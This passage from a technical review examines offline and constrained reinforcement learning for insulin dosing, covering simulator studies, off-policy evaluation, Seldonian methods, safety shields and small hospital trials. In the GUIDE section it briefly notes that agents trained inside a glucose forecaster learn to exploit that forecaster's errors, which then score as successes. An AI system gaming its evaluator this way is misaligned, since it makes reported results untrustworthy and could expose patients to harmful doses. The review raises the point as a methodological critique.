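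TD3-BC needed roughly 100 days of records to beat PID and did poorly with about 20. Collecting 100 days of records from a patient is realistic, unlike the years of practice that online agents need.

### Missing readings, wrong meal counts and weak demonstrators

Emerson and colleagues then tested TD3-BC under harder conditions, including a sensor that failed once or twice a day for up to 30 minutes. Time in range fell by as much as 7.3 points, although the gaps covered at most 4% of the day. The policy still beat PID by at least 2.8 points. The drop probably occurred because the researchers filled the gaps with the target glucose level, which the policy couldn't distinguish from a real reading. They chose that value so that PID wouldn't give a large dose blindly. Marking the filled-in values as missing would probably recover part of the loss.

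In another test, the virtual patients overestimated the carbohydrate in every meal by an average of 20% or 40%, and so took too much bolus insulin. With the 40% error, TD3-BC spent 0.6 points less time below range than PID. This result is useful because overestimation is common. Emerson and colleagues cite a study in which about 82% of participants overestimated the carbohydrate in common foods. Time in range rose for both controllers as the error grew, because the extra insulin flattened the peaks after meals. This didn't mean the dosing was safer, since extra insulin also makes lows more likely.

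TD3-BC also kept an advantage of at least 3.7 points when mealtimes varied and at least 5.9 points when the sensor produced compression lows.

The most important test changed the demonstrator, the controller whose doses are in the records. Emerson and colleagues collected new records using the PID settings that had ranked 10th and 20th in tuning. When TD3-BC learned from the 20th-ranked settings, its time in range was 3.9 percentage points higher than the demonstrator's and its time below range was 4.7 points lower. But compared with the TD3-BC policy that had learned from the best settings, its time in range was 13.2 points lower, a difference of more than three hours a day, and its time below range was 8.1 points higher. If the better policy's time below range was the 0.2% in the table, the weaker one's was over 8%, twice the limit for most adults.

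Offline learning improved on poor treatment, but the resulting treatment was still not good. This is a serious limit, because the people with the most to gain from a new controller often have records that show a lot of poor control.

### Training on real records

The noise that Emerson and colleagues added to the doses gave their agents data in which insulin varied independently of meals and glucose, a kind of variation that most patients' records lack. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* criticises the study for adding this noise and for using only simulated data. Its researchers work with Diabeloop, which makes the automated insulin delivery system DBLG1. They trained the same three methods on 6.9 million steps from 100 DBLG1 users, then tested the policies in a simulator.

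TD3-BC again did best, with 74.4% of the time in range and 2.7% below it, compared with 69.9% and 3.6% for the controller in the records. However, a separate rule stopped all insulin when a straight-line forecast predicted low glucose, so these results reflect the combined effect of the policy and the rule. The researchers also seem to have chosen the training settings by testing policies in the simulator, which Emerson and colleagues had avoided.

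CQL came last, with 57.8% of time in range and 9.9% below range. Its time below range was the highest in this study, although it had been the lowest in Emerson and colleagues' study. The "conservative" in conservative Q-learning refers to its low estimates of Q-values, and an agent with such estimates can still give too much insulin.

### Scoring a policy inside a forecaster

Some later studies replace the standard simulator with a model fitted to each patient's own data. This reflects patients' real habits and glucose patterns, but the results then depend on a model that may misestimate the effect of insulin.

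In GUIDE (April 2026), Khamesian and colleagues trained a forecaster called Glimmer on the first 80% of each person's data from 25 adults on automated insulin delivery. Once an hour, an agent recommends doing nothing, eating 5 to 50 grams of carbohydrate or injecting 2 to 15 units of insulin. Glimmer then forecasts the next hour of glucose, and the forecast becomes part of the agent's next input. This repeats for 24 hours.

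The training data for GUIDE's offline methods also came from Glimmer. The researchers generated a fixed set of simulated days from 100 starting points per person. The methods were offline in the sense that the agents couldn't gather more data during training, and they didn't learn directly from what the patients had done. The researchers also scored every policy in Glimmer, using starting points from a later part of the records and assuming that users followed every recommendation. CQL-BC in the table is CQL with behaviour cloning added.

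| Policy | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL-BC, offline | 85.5% | 0.5% | 15.2% |
| TD3-BC, offline | 83.8% | 0.5% | 15.4% |
| PPO, online | 78.5% | 0.9% | 15.6% |
| Random recommendations | 61.8% | 5.9% | 20.7% |
| The patients' real records | 77.4% | 1.4% | 29.1% |

In the row for random recommendations, the coefficient of variation for glucose was 20.7%, well below the 29.1% that the same people had in real life, even though eating and injecting at random should make glucose swing wildly. Glimmer probably smooths out much of this variation, which makes staying in range easier. The eight-point lead of CQL-BC over the real records is therefore weak evidence of a benefit. Khamesian and colleagues present the records only as context, since the conditions differ.

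The comparison between algorithms is fairer because they all used the same forecaster. CQL-BC clearly beat PPO but not TD3-BC. An agent trained in a forecaster still learns to exploit the forecaster's errors, though, and a test in the same forecaster counts those errors as successes. In Namazi and Shakeri's simulation, a network trained with a similar loss predicted the wrong direction of effect at one hour for about nine in ten extra boluses. The personal forecasters in GUIDE may do better, but the paper doesn't test how their predictions change with the dose. Scoring the policies in a separate model with known insulin effects would be a much stronger check.

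Khamesian and colleagues also compared the recommendations with each person's habits, using features such as the number of boluses and average meal size. They emphasise a cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 means the features are in the same proportions. But the recommended features differed from the patient's own by 84% on average, so many people would have to greatly change their routines.

Deng, Arao and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, trained BCQ and TD3-BC on real records from six people in the OhioT1DM dataset. They fitted equations for glucose, insulin and exercise to the same records, then used these equations, with the recorded meals and exercise, to simulate each patient for testing. From 10,000 training episodes, they kept the policy from the one with the highest reward. Both methods improved time in range for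 all six people, but the researchers tested each policy on the same people, weeks and equations they had used to choose it.

Deng and colleagues also allowed doses of up to twice the recorded maximum, where neither the offline methods nor the fitted equations have any data. Only one of the six people had notable lows, so the study is better evidence about treating highs than about preventing lows, as the researchers acknowledge.

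### Final or best weights

The online agent in Emerson and colleagues' study drove glucose below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL in 13.3% of runs. Fox and colleagues reported catastrophic failures in 0.07% of runs for a very similar agent. They used a narrower definition of failure, counting only glucose below 5 mg/dL, but most of the difference in rates probably comes from which version of the policy each team tested.

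Training changes a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and a policy can get much worse from one epoch to the next. Emerson and colleagues tested the final weights, while Fox and colleagues tested the policy for ten days after every epoch and kept the best version that passed their safety check. When Fox and colleagues used the final weights instead, almost half of their runs ended in catastrophic failure.

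The best weights show how well a fixed policy can work if its designers can test many versions first, while the final weights show how far the training process can be trusted when nobody checks the result. Emerson and colleagues chose the final weights because they expect a device to keep adapting to its user. If a manufacturer instead froze a policy and tested it before release, the best weights would be the fairer measure. But selecting the best weights requires a simulator, because ten days of testing after each of 300 epochs would take more than eight years per patient.

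Emerson and colleagues' results therefore show that offline training was far more stable than this online algorithm, but not that the best offline policy is better than the best online one.

Rare failures are also easy to miss. Fox and colleagues found 20 catastrophic failures in 9,000 ten-day runs of their transferred policies, but none in the first five test seeds, which cover more than 12 years of simulated treatment. At the overall rate of one failure per 4,500 days, a sample of that size has a 37% chance of containing no failures. The zeros in Emerson and colleagues' table don't rule out rare failures either. If an offline policy failed in 0.22% of runs, as the transferred policies did, 270 runs would show no failures more than half the time.

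### Estimating results from old records

Off-policy evaluation uses existing records to estimate how a new policy would perform, without giving patients any of its doses. Most medical research on offline learning depends on it. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* and found that 45 evaluated their policies only on historical data, two used a simulated environment, and three ran a trial in people.

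Importance sampling is the classical method. It gives each recorded day more weight if the new policy would have been likely to give the same doses:

weight of a day = product over all decisions of (new policy's probability of the recorded dose ÷ old policy's probability of it)

The new policy's estimated daily reward is the average of each day's total reward times its weight. With enough data, this estimate is accurate if the records include everything that influenced the doses and the old policy had some chance of giving any dose the new one would give.

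"Enough" is the problem. Suppose the old controller gives a small dose half the time and nothing otherwise, and the new one gives the dose 60% of the time. The ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 for the dose and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for no dose, so the two policies are quite alike. But a controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. A day on which the old controller happened to give the dose every time gets a weight of

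1.2²⁸⁸ ≈ 6 × 10²²

An ordinary day, when the dose is given half the time, gets a weight of about 0.003. The estimate depends almost entirely on rare days with huge weights, and the records will contain hardly any of them. By a standard approximation, researchers would need about 80,000 recorded days, or 220 years, to learn as much about the new policy as they would from using it for one day.

This problem is worse with real pumps, because many of their algorithms always give the same dose in the same situation. If the new policy always gives a different dose, every weight is zero and the records yield no estimate. Scoring four-hour windows would reduce the largest weight in the example to about 6,300, but it would leave out anything that happens after each window ends.

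Fitted Q-evaluation avoids multiplying ratios. It trains a Q-network on the records as usual, except that the target uses the dose the new policy would give next:

target = reward + γ × Q-value of the new policy's next dose

*End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* uses the Q-value to estimate time in range directly. If the reward is 1 for a reading in range and 0 otherwise, multiplying the Q-value by 1 − γ gives the share of time in range. With γ = 0.99, a Q-value of 70 means 70% of the time is in range. But as noted at the start of this section, the Q-value is a guess when the new policy's dose isn't in the records.

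The Diabeloop researchers applied the method to 25 further users, adapting the policy to each person using about three months of data. They estimated that time in range rose by one percentage point on average, that time below range also rose by one point, and that time above range didn't change. The three shares have to add up to 100%, so these estimates can't all be right. A separate network produced each one, and nothing forces their outputs to be consistent. The researchers caution that fitted Q-evaluation is better at ranking policies than at giving accurate values.

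Frost and colleagues checked the method's predictions by running the policies in the UVA/Padova simulator. With unprocessed records, the predictions were reasonably accurate. With records averaged into two-hour or four-hour blocks, the method predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, and the policies at best matched the controller recorded in the data. Such averaging is common, and 43 of the 50 studies in their review used resampled data.

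Averaging does this partly by making effects appear to come before their causes. In intensive care records, staff typically raised insulin about 14 minutes after a high reading. If both events fall in the same block, the processed data pair the insulin change with glucose from the previous block, so the high reading seems to follow the extra insulin. Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of such pairs.

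The good result with unprocessed records is probably close to a best case. The simulated dataset had 10 million ten-minute steps, or about 190 years of treatment. The controller that produced it varied its doses at random, and the records included every meal.

Picking the policy with the best estimated score also tends to make that score too optimistic. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, researchers trained 200 models on hospital records and kept the one that scored best under fitted Q-evaluation on their internal test set. On that set, the model scored 0.0 and the clinicians −1.29. On data from elsewhere, the scores were −0.63 and −1.02, so the model's advantage shrank by about 70%. Differences between the patients may explain part of the drop, but choosing the highest of 200 uncertain scores would cause a drop even if the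 patients were alike.

### Causes that the records leave out

Confounding affects offline policies as well as forecasters. *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) covers 376,310 insulin decisions for 12,209 intensive care patients. Offline agents trained on these data scored better than the clinicians under fitted Q-evaluation, but Frost and Harris caution that staff also respond to things missing from the records, such as how a patient looks.

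Suppose a nurse sees that a patient is sweating and confused, and cuts the insulin before taking another reading. Glucose drops anyway because earlier insulin is still acting, so the records contain a cut in insulin followed by low glucose. For patients who had the same recorded glucose but looked well, the records contain an unchanged rate followed by normal glucose. An agent trained on these records will learn to leave the rate unchanged, which is wrong for the sweating patient.

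BCQ, CQL and TD3-BC offer little protection here because both decisions appear often in the records, so neither Q-value is extrapolated. Fitted Q-evaluation would also give the policy a good score, since it learns from the same misleading pairs. Adding more patients from the same hospital would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

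## Limits and checks on a learned policy's doses

A policy can score well on old records or in a simulator and still give a dangerous dose, so researchers add safeguards that don't rely on the reward alone. They can limit harm during training, require evidence before a dosing rule changes, or check each dose before the patient receives it.

### Training under a limit

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm separate from reward. At each step the agent receives a reward and also a cost, and training searches for the policy with

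the highest expected total reward, provided that expected total cost ≤ limit

Suppose a policy may spend at most 1% of the day below 70 mg/dL. Of the two hypothetical policies in the section on rewards, A (0.5%) is allowed and B (3.0%) is not, however much time in range B adds. A fixed penalty in the reward can't guarantee that B is rejected, because enough extra time in range could outweigh the penalty.

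The Lagrangian method is the most common way to train under such a limit. It uses a penalty after all, but adjusts its size during training:

score = reward − λ × cost

new λ = old λ + step size × (average cost − limit), but never below zero

For example, suppose the limit is 15 minutes per day below 70 mg/dL, the step size is 0.05 and λ is 2. If the current policy averages 35 minutes, λ rises to 3, so the agent gives up more reward to avoid each minute of low glucose. If the average later drops to 10 minutes, λ falls by 0.25. The designer sets the limit in clinical terms, and training adjusts the penalty to enforce it.

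The limit applies to an average, which can hide a lot of harm. If nine patients spend 0.2% of their time below range and a tenth spends 8%, the average is 0.98% and the policy meets the 1% limit, even though the tenth patient has almost two hours of low glucose a day. Averaging over days has the same effect. Someone who has no lows for nine days and then two hours and 24 minutes of them on the tenth averages exactly 1%. Setting a separate limit for each training patient would fix the problem of averaging across patients, but it wouldn't cover anyone outside the training set.

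### Changing a dosing rule only with evidence

Another approach is to keep the current treatment unless the patient's own data show that a new rule is safe. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, call algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines a measure of harm and a risk level δ, and the algorithm has to satisfy

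probability of returning a rule that increases harm ≤ δ

The probability is taken over the data the algorithm might have received, since an unlucky sample can make a bad rule look safe. In the general version, the algorithm uses one part of the data to pick a promising rule and the other part to test it. If the rule fails the test, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the treatment stays unchanged. In a University of Massachusetts Amherst announcement, Thomas words the instruction for an insulin pump this way: "don't make changes that would increase the frequency of hypoglycemia".

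Their diabetes example adjusts the carbohydrate ratio and correction factor of a bolus calculator that ignores insulin on board, for one virtual adult. A clinician first proposes a range of 8.5 to 11 grams per unit for the ratio and 10 to 15 mg/dL per unit for the factor. Each day the person uses a pair of settings drawn at random from those ranges. The algorithm then considers 27 narrower ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area.

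This design avoids the enormous weights that make importance sampling impractical for a pump that decides every five minutes. Here there is one random choice a day, and about a quarter of the recorded days fall inside any given candidate range. The estimate for a candidate is essentially the average over those days, although the researchers also used an approximate model of the patient to reduce the noise. A candidate passes if

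its average safety score − margin > current average safety score + margin

Each margin is about three standard errors because the algorithm makes 28 estimates from the same data, and the chance that any of them is off by more than its margin must be kept to 5%.

The researchers compared this with a standard algorithm that picks the candidate with the best estimated reward and has no safety test. Its reward penalised low glucose more than high glucose, but in many of the 200 trials it still chose settings that increased lows, especially when it had little data. The Seldonian algorithm never chose such settings, but it took longer to act. It began to make changes frequently after 100 to 150 days of data, whereas the standard algorithm's choices were safe at least 95% of the time after roughly 75 days. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Preventing undesirable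 behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), again with no increase in lows in 200 trials. They found improvements with one to five months of data, which is about as long as patients usually wait between appointments to adjust these settings.

An advantage of this guarantee is that it covers one person, whereas a trial usually shows only that a treatment is better on average for a group. But it is narrower than it sounds:

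- It compares the new rule with the old one. If the old settings cause frequent lows, the new ones may too.
- The harm score is an average of squared distances below 108 mg/dL, so it also counts normal readings such as 90. It can improve while severe lows become slightly more common.
- It doesn't cover the data collection. The clinician's range included settings that often caused lows in this virtual adult, and the person has to use them on some days.
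- The test assumes that the patient's response to insulin stays the same, which growth, illness or a new exercise habit would change.
- Each use carries its own risk. Twelve monthly updates, each with a 5% chance of a harmful change, would have a 46% chance of at least one.

The version tested here is also only "quasi-Seldonian", because its margins rely on a statistical approximation. Thomas and colleagues say that stricter margins often need an impractical amount of data. They present the example as a proof of principle and say that the algorithm isn't meant for direct clinical use. The algorithm would be hard to extend to a neural policy that makes hundreds of dosing decisions a day, because the importance weights would become enormous again.

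### Eight constrained algorithms on new patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng tested constrained training more broadly in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, training eight constrained algorithms in a simulator based on the UVA/Padova equations. Two of them, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag, are plain Lagrangian methods. CPO, or constrained policy optimisation, instead keeps each update small and estimates how it will change the cost, so that the cost stays under its limit.

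The agent recommends boluses and snacks, while basal insulin stays fixed. It receives the sensor reading and its trend, insulin on board, and the time and size of the next scheduled meal, so meals are effectively announced. The researchers trained separate policies for three treatment settings (type 1 diabetes, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one) and three age groups. Each policy was trained on one virtual patient for five million steps, or about 47 years of treatment. They tested it for seven days on the other nine patients in the group, with no further training.

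| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.5 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 |

Seven algorithms lost 8 to 13 percentage points, or two to three hours a day, and their average Kovatchev risk rose by 1.6 to 2.8. PCPO gained slightly, but this means little because it had already failed on its training patient.

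Training on a single patient probably explains much of the drop, because a policy that has dosed only one body can't learn that the same glucose pattern calls for different doses in different people. Kwon and colleagues chose this design to imitate a shortage of patient data. The same simulator could provide many virtual patients for training, but they report no policy trained that way. They also didn't train policies on the nine test patients, so part of the drop may occur because some of those patients are harder to control. Without an unconstrained algorithm for comparison, the experiment can't show whether constraints make the drop larger or smaller. It does show that a policy can perform well on the patient it trained on and clearly worse on another.

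The limit was also loose. By the published formula, a steady glucose level of 50 mg/dL scores about 1.2 per five-minute step, the same as a steady 280. If the limit of 100 applies to the simple total over a one-day training episode, a policy could leave someone at 50 mg/dL for seven hours and still satisfy it.

### A shield that forecasts each dose

Kwon and colleagues' remedy is a shield, a check that works on top of a finished policy without retraining it. What it does depends on current glucose:

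- Below 60 mg/dL, it strongly favours a rescue snack, such as 15 grams of carbohydrate, and penalises every bolus.
- From 60 to 80 mg/dL, it makes no forecasts.
- At 80 mg/dL or above, it takes the boluses that the policy rates most highly and pairs each with every possible snack size, including none. A forecaster predicts two hours of glucose for each pair. The shield penalises any pair whose forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat under 180.

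It also discourages all but the smallest boluses when glucose is between 70 and 180. The forecasts have an effect only when at least one of them crosses a threshold. For the seven algorithms that trained successfully, the shield intervened in 28 to 34% of decisions, so it was responsible for a substantial part of the dosing.

The table shows how much the shield changed time in range for the new patients, in percentage points. The change in the coefficient of variation is in brackets, where a plus sign means glucose swung more widely.

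| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with a pump | Type 2 without a pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 (−2.6) | +13.5 (−6.7) | +5.2 (−2.8) |
| CUP | −0.2 (−0.7) | +4.2 (+0.5) | +3.7 (−3.9) |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 (−4.3) | +3.5 (−0.4) | +5.4 (−1.5) |
| CRPO | +7.8 (−1.2) | +8.0 (0.0) | +11.8 (−7.3) |
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 (−3.2) | +14.2 (−5.5) | +4.5 (+4.4) |
| RCPO | +6.9 (−3.9) | +12.7 (−0.8) | +0.9 (+5.0) |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 (−0.4) | +4.1 (−0.8) | +0.7 (+5.5) |
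| PCPO | −0.1 (−3.6) | +2.0 (−0.1) | +2.9 (−0.5) |

The paper gives an average gain of 6.08 points for type 1, which matches the average over only the six algorithms that improved; the average over all eight is 4.5. Gains were largest in type 2 with a pump, at up to 14 points. In type 2 without a pump, the shield made glucose noticeably more variable for three algorithms, two of which gained less than a point of time in range. Kwon and colleagues attribute the extra variability to rescue snacks, which raise glucose quickly, and consider it a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding a severe low. Their view is plausible, but it would be more convincing if TRPO-Lag had gained more than 0.7 points.

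Another test simulated patients who follow only some of the recommendations. When patients followed half of them, the shield still added 1.9 to 5.0 points, averaged over the three treatment settings. However, the researchers picked the penalty strength that gave the highest time in range, which favours the shield. CPO's gain under full compliance was 3.5 points in this test, compared with an average of 7.8 in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

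### What the shield's guarantee covers

Kwon and colleagues also prove that any dose the shield allows will keep glucose at or above 70 mg/dL for two hours with probability at least 95%. They assume that, with probability 95%, the forecaster overestimates glucose by no more than 10 mg/dL at any point in those two hours. The shield allows a dose only if forecast glucose never drops below 80 mg/dL, so an overestimate of at most 10 leaves true glucose at or above 70.

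The guarantee covers one decision, and a policy that acts every five minutes makes 288 a day. Five per cent of 288 is about 14, so on an average day glucose could drop below 70 within two hours of 14 allowed decisions. One low can fall within two hours of 24 successive decisions, so there may be fewer than 14 separate lows. If every low were counted 24 times in this way, 14 decisions a day would amount to about four lows a week. The theorem also doesn't cover what happens after two hours, when much of a bolus may still be acting.

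The proof also has a gap. The 95% figure applies to doses chosen without regard to their forecasts, but the shield allows doses because their forecasts look safe. Suppose a policy proposes 1,000 doses, of which 900 would lower glucose to 65 mg/dL. Forecast errors let 5% of those, or 45, through the shield. If all 100 safe doses also pass, 45 of the 145 allowed doses, or 31%, cause a low. A good policy proposes few dangerous doses, so a much smaller share of its allowed doses would cause lows. But the shield is meant for new patients, for whom the policy's proposals are less reliable.

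Comparing several doses makes the problem worse, as it does when a controller searches for the best plan. If all ten candidates are dangerous and their forecast errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes, and the shield then steers the policy towards it. For the theorem to hold, the forecaster would have to be accurate for the dose finally selected.

The forecaster probably isn't accurate enough even for a fixed dose. The margin of 10 mg/dL is about twice its RMSE of 4.4 mg/dL in the main accuracy test. On patients it hadn't trained on, its mean absolute error was much larger:

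| | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 30.0 | 16.3 | 12.8 |
| Type 2 with a pump | 20.0 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Type 2 without a pump | 19.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

In five of the nine groups, the average error exceeds the 10 mg/dL margin. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a forecaster needs a mean absolute error below about 4.9 mg/dL to keep any overestimate within 10 mg/dL 95% of the time, even at a single moment. No group's error is close to that low. On the same assumption, the forecast for adults with type 1 diabetes would be more than 10 mg/dL too high about 27% of the time. These errors were also measured on doses that a policy had chosen in the ordinary way, and the paper doesn't report how well the forecaster predicts the effect of changing a dose. This matters because a forecaster that had wrongly learned that insulin raises glucose would penalise the safer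 doses.

The shield as built is also weaker than the one in the theorem, because it only makes flagged doses less likely. The policy gives each option a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The shield subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the score of a flagged option, depending on the algorithm. Subtracting 5 divides the odds of that option by about 150. This lowers the probability of a dangerous dose from 90% to about 6%, but from 99.9% to only 87%. A penalty of 10 would lower the 99.9% to about 4%. When every candidate gets the same penalty, their relative odds don't change.

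The pause in forecast checks between 60 and 80 mg/dL leaves another gap, because someone at 78 mg/dL and falling gets no check even though a low is close. Kwon and colleagues added the pause because small amounts of noise in this range made the shield repeatedly recommend snacks. Fixed rules cover part of the range, since the simulator rejects any bolus when glucose is below 70 mg/dL and the shield still discourages larger boluses above that level.

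None of this invalidates the measured improvement, because the simulations tested the shield as built, with all its errors. But those simulated results are the evidence for the shield, and the theorem adds very little to them.

### Fixed rules

Simpler checks need no forecaster. The simulator rejects boluses when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, enforces a minimum time between boluses and allows at most eight a day. It applies these checks to every policy, so even the "unshielded" results come from a partly protected system.

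A cap on each dose limits the damage from a single mistake but not from several in a row. With a cap of 3 units and a minimum gap of one hour, four boluses in just over three hours could add up to 12 units. For the person from the first section, whose glucose falls 20 mg/dL per unit, that is enough to lower glucose by 240 mg/dL. A cap on insulin on board deals with this better because it limits the total.

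Suspending insulin when glucose is low has a different weakness: it often comes too late. If this person is at 100 mg/dL with 3 units still active and no food being absorbed, glucose will fall towards 40 even if the pump stops immediately.

Kwon and colleagues compared their forecasting shield with a set of fixed rules. The rules block boluses and require a snack when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, block boluses when it is below 100 and falling, and force a correction bolus when it is above 250 and insulin on board is under 2 units. The table shows the results for new patients with type 1 diabetes. These results come from an appendix, and its averages differ slightly from those in the main results.

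| Policy and check | Time in range | Low events | High events | Kovatchev risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no shield | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| CPO, forecasting shield | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |
| PPO-Lag, no shield | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lag, fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lag, forecasting shield | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |

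The paper describes this as a failure of fixed rules, because risk rose and, for most algorithms, time in range fell. However, the rules produced fewer lows than the forecasting shield for all eight algorithms in type 1. If low events are a share of readings, the rules met the clinical goal of under 4% for seven algorithms, while the forecasting shield met it for none. High events under the rules, at 7% and 14% here, were well within the goal of 25%. Kovatchev risk treats 180 mg/dL as equally bad as 70, so fewer lows do little to offset more highs in the score. Someone who no longer notices lows might well prefer the fixed rules.

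That comparison needs some caution, because the paper doesn't define the events exactly and the three percentages in each row don't add up to 100. The rules also didn't accurately reproduce low-glucose suspension in a commercial pump. They blocked boluses but left basal insulin running, and the forced correction above 250 mg/dL added insulin. Kwon and colleagues describe a cycle in which such a correction causes low glucose, which triggers a snack that raises glucose again. Rules that only reduced insulin would avoid the first step.

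### A gate with a measured margin

The shield's margin of 10 mg/dL was fixed in advance, although the forecaster's errors differ greatly between groups. Conformal calibration instead sets the margin from the forecaster's past errors. Suppose a researcher compares 99 held-out forecasts with the true readings, sorts them from smallest to largest overestimate, and finds that the 95th was 18 mg/dL too high. Subtracting 18 from each new forecast gives a lower bound that should hold 95% of the time, so a forecast of 85 has a lower bound of 67. The method doesn't assume that errors follow a bell curve, but it does require new errors to come from the same conditions as the old ones. A new patient or a new dosing policy breaks that requirement.

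*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) uses this method in a controller called TSODE. Every three minutes, a policy proposes a bolus of 0 to 3 units based only on current glucose and its trend. The controller adds insulin for scheduled or predicted meals, and a forecaster then predicts glucose for the next 30 minutes. The gate checks that a weighted average of the predicted glucose is high enough and that glucose isn't falling too fast. Both checks include a margin for error. If the dose fails, the gate searches for the largest reduced dose that passes, and gives no dose if it finds none. The controller then applies fixed rules, including a cap on insulin on board and a lower cap late at night.

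Unlike Kwon and colleagues' penalties, this gate can stop a dose, but it has several weak points. Its thirty-minute prediction window is too short to show most of a bolus's effect. The average gives more weight to the earliest predictions, so a dip at the end counts least. The controller skips the gate when glucose is high and rising, which is typical after a meal and is when insulin doses are most likely to stack. At those times, safety depends on the fixed rules, because the policy's input doesn't include insulin on board.

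| Controller | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL | Mean glucose, mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSODE | 83.8% | 8.8% | 124 |
| PID | 77.6% | 21.8% | 99 |
| Model predictive control with a learned policy | 75.9% | 23.1% | 101 |

These are averages for virtual adults over 14 days, with the same four meals at the same times every day. The 87.9% time in range in the abstract matches the average of the three patients whose results the paper lists individually.

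With TSODE, time below range was 8.8%, which is more than two hours a day and over twice the limit for most adults. Liu and colleagues emphasise that this was about 60% lower than with the other two controllers, but those controllers kept mean glucose around 100 mg/dL and left people low for more than five hours a day, so they were badly tuned for safety. Fox and colleagues' PID controller had a median time below range of about 2%. Liu and colleagues also don't test TSODE with the gate removed, so the improvement could come from the gate, the fixed rules, the meal insulin or a higher average glucose.

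## What trials in people have shown

Almost all the learned policies described so far have been tested only on virtual patients. Trials in people have been small and short, and most tested algorithms that learn or adapt without reinforcement learning.

### RL-DITR in hospital patients

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin injections for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They built it from the records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai. One network, the patient model, forecasts glucose at seven points in the day. They trained the dosing policy on those forecasts, with an extra loss term to bring its doses closer to the ones doctors had given. This term probably matters for safety, because the patient model's forecasts were wrong by about 38 mg/dL on average.

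The reward is 1 near 112 mg/dL, about 0 at 180, and −1 for any reading below 70, so a reading of 40 scores no worse than a reading of 69. (The paper calls this the Magni function, but the constants are Kovatchev's. The printed formula also has a misplaced bracket, and these values assume the standard one.)

RL-DITR's mean absolute error was 1.10 units, according to the abstract. This is the average difference between its doses and the doses doctors gave in the records, so it measures agreement with doctors, not benefit to patients. If a doctor gave 10 units and the patient's glucose fell to 55 mg/dL, repeating that dose would count as no error, and recommending a safer 8 units would count as an error of 2 units.

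Wang and colleagues also compared RL-DITR with a panel of three specialists on 226 doses. Its error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with four to seven years' experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. The panel is a better standard than the records, but the error still measures agreement with the panel's doses.

They also report that patients did better when their actual dose was close to the one RL-DITR suggested. Confounding could explain this, because doctors probably depart from typical doses mostly for patients whose glucose is hard to control, and those patients would do worse anyway.

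The trial had 16 patients, lasted up to five days and had no comparison group. The treating doctor confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject any of them. Between the first and last 24 hours, time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while time below 70 mg/dL barely changed (1.2% to 1.3%). Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia or high glucose with ketosis, an early sign of ketoacidosis.

Patients admitted to hospital for glucose control usually improve, especially on standard meals. In Wang and colleagues' trial of RL-DITR, average fingerstick glucose fell by 2.5 mmol/L (45 mg/dL). The researchers had assumed a fall of the same size when calculating how many patients they needed, based on earlier results from doctors adjusting insulin themselves. The improvement is therefore about what one would expect without RL-DITR.

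The absence of severe lows is also weak evidence of safety, because the trial covered at most 80 patient-days. Even if severe lows happened once every 27 patient-days, which would be dangerously high, a trial of this size would have about a one in 20 chance of recording none.

Researchers have also tried reinforcement learning for dosing insulin when aerobic exercise follows a high-fat meal. *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* describes that work as a proof of concept, not an established part of care.

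### The iNCDSS trial

An overlapping group of researchers in Shanghai ran a larger trial. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomised 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. For five days, one group received doses recommended by a system called iNCDSS, and the other doses chosen by endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience.

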